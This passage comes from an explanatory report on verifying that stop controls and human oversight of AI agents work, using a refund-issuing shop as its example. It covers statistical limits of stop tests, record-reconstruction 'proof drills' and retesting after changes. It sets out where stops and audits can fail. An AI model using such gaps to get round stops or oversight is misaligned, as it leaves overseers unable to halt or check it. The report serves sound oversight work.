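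These objections apply fully to the human part of a stop. To show that a supervisor misses fewer than 1% of forged tickets, the shop would need to test her on about 300 forgeries, and she would have to catch every one. If one ticket in twenty were a forgery hidden among genuine ones, she would have to review 6,000 tickets, which would take 75 hours at 45 seconds each. The result would apply only to her, under test conditions.

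The mechanical part is much easier to test because a refund either commits after a stop or doesn't, and a program can run the trials overnight. The missing threshold for an acceptable failure rate is still a problem, but a company can set one based on the damage a failed stop could do. If the shop stops 50 runs a year and a failed stop costs $80, a 1% failure rate costs it $40 a year on average. The same rate could be far too high for a system that pays a large company's wages.

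Langer and colleagues suggest starting with a checklist and adding an experiment if the result is unclear. For a stop button, the checklist could instead require test results from the start, including the number of trials in each phase, the control runs and the slowest stop.

Joshi's checklist comes close to this, because each of its 30 items has a matching test. He applied it to his own harness and found that 11 items held, 14 did not and 5 remained untested. The item on stopping failed because of the 30-second command. His regular tests had missed this problem, so an auditor who accepted those tests would have missed it too. Joshi was the only assessor of his own software, but he had little to gain from reporting 14 failures.

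### Proof drills test the records

The Regulatory Review's *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills* proposes a cheaper exercise. A team takes one recent case that AI influenced and reconstructs it from the company's records within a fixed time. The proposal mentions 72 hours as a possible starting point and recommends adjusting it to the risk. The resulting file should show:

- what the system received, what it produced and what people changed, with times
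- which version of the model, instructions and settings was running
- which information shaped the outcome and where it came from
- who was responsible, what they checked and what the company changed afterwards

At the shop, an auditor might pick a refund that somebody stopped last month and ask for its file. If the shop can't produce the gate's entries or say which version was running, someone has to fix the gap and repeat the drill. Under the proposal, such a gap is a sign of weak controls but doesn't prove wrongdoing.

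A drill can show that the shop can explain a stop, but not that the next stop will work. A pipeline with perfect records could document every late refund. A few drills also provide little statistical evidence. After twelve monthly drills without a failure, the shop might still be unable to reconstruct as many as 22% of cases. (The 3/*n* rule, which is less accurate for small numbers, gives 25%.) The auditor should also choose the case, since a company could pick one with a complete file.

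### When to test again

A test result applies only to the version tested. Khan describes his measurements as a snapshot of current releases and argues that frameworks should ship with tests of their stop functions, so that developers notice when an update breaks a stop function.

Such tests help only if they cover the way the company runs the software. Joshi's harness can run in more than one mode. When he ran every test scenario in two of them, he found that 32 stored reference results and six test files for one mode had been failing unnoticed, because the default test run used the other mode.

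The shop should repeat the full set of stops in every phase when it installs a new version of the gate or framework, or adds a tool, queue or sub-agent. When it changes the model, it should repeat the tests that use a real model, because the new one may be more likely to request several actions at once. Langer and colleagues also raise the question of whether to repeat oversight tests when the staff changes, since a new supervisor may be slower to recognise a forged ticket.

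Some changes happen without the shop's knowledge. The payment company may start to process refunds faster, or the model's provider may change how it handles parallel tool calls. So the shop also needs scheduled tests, for example 300 stops per phase every week. It can pool several weeks' results to get a lower bound, but only if nothing relevant has changed in between.
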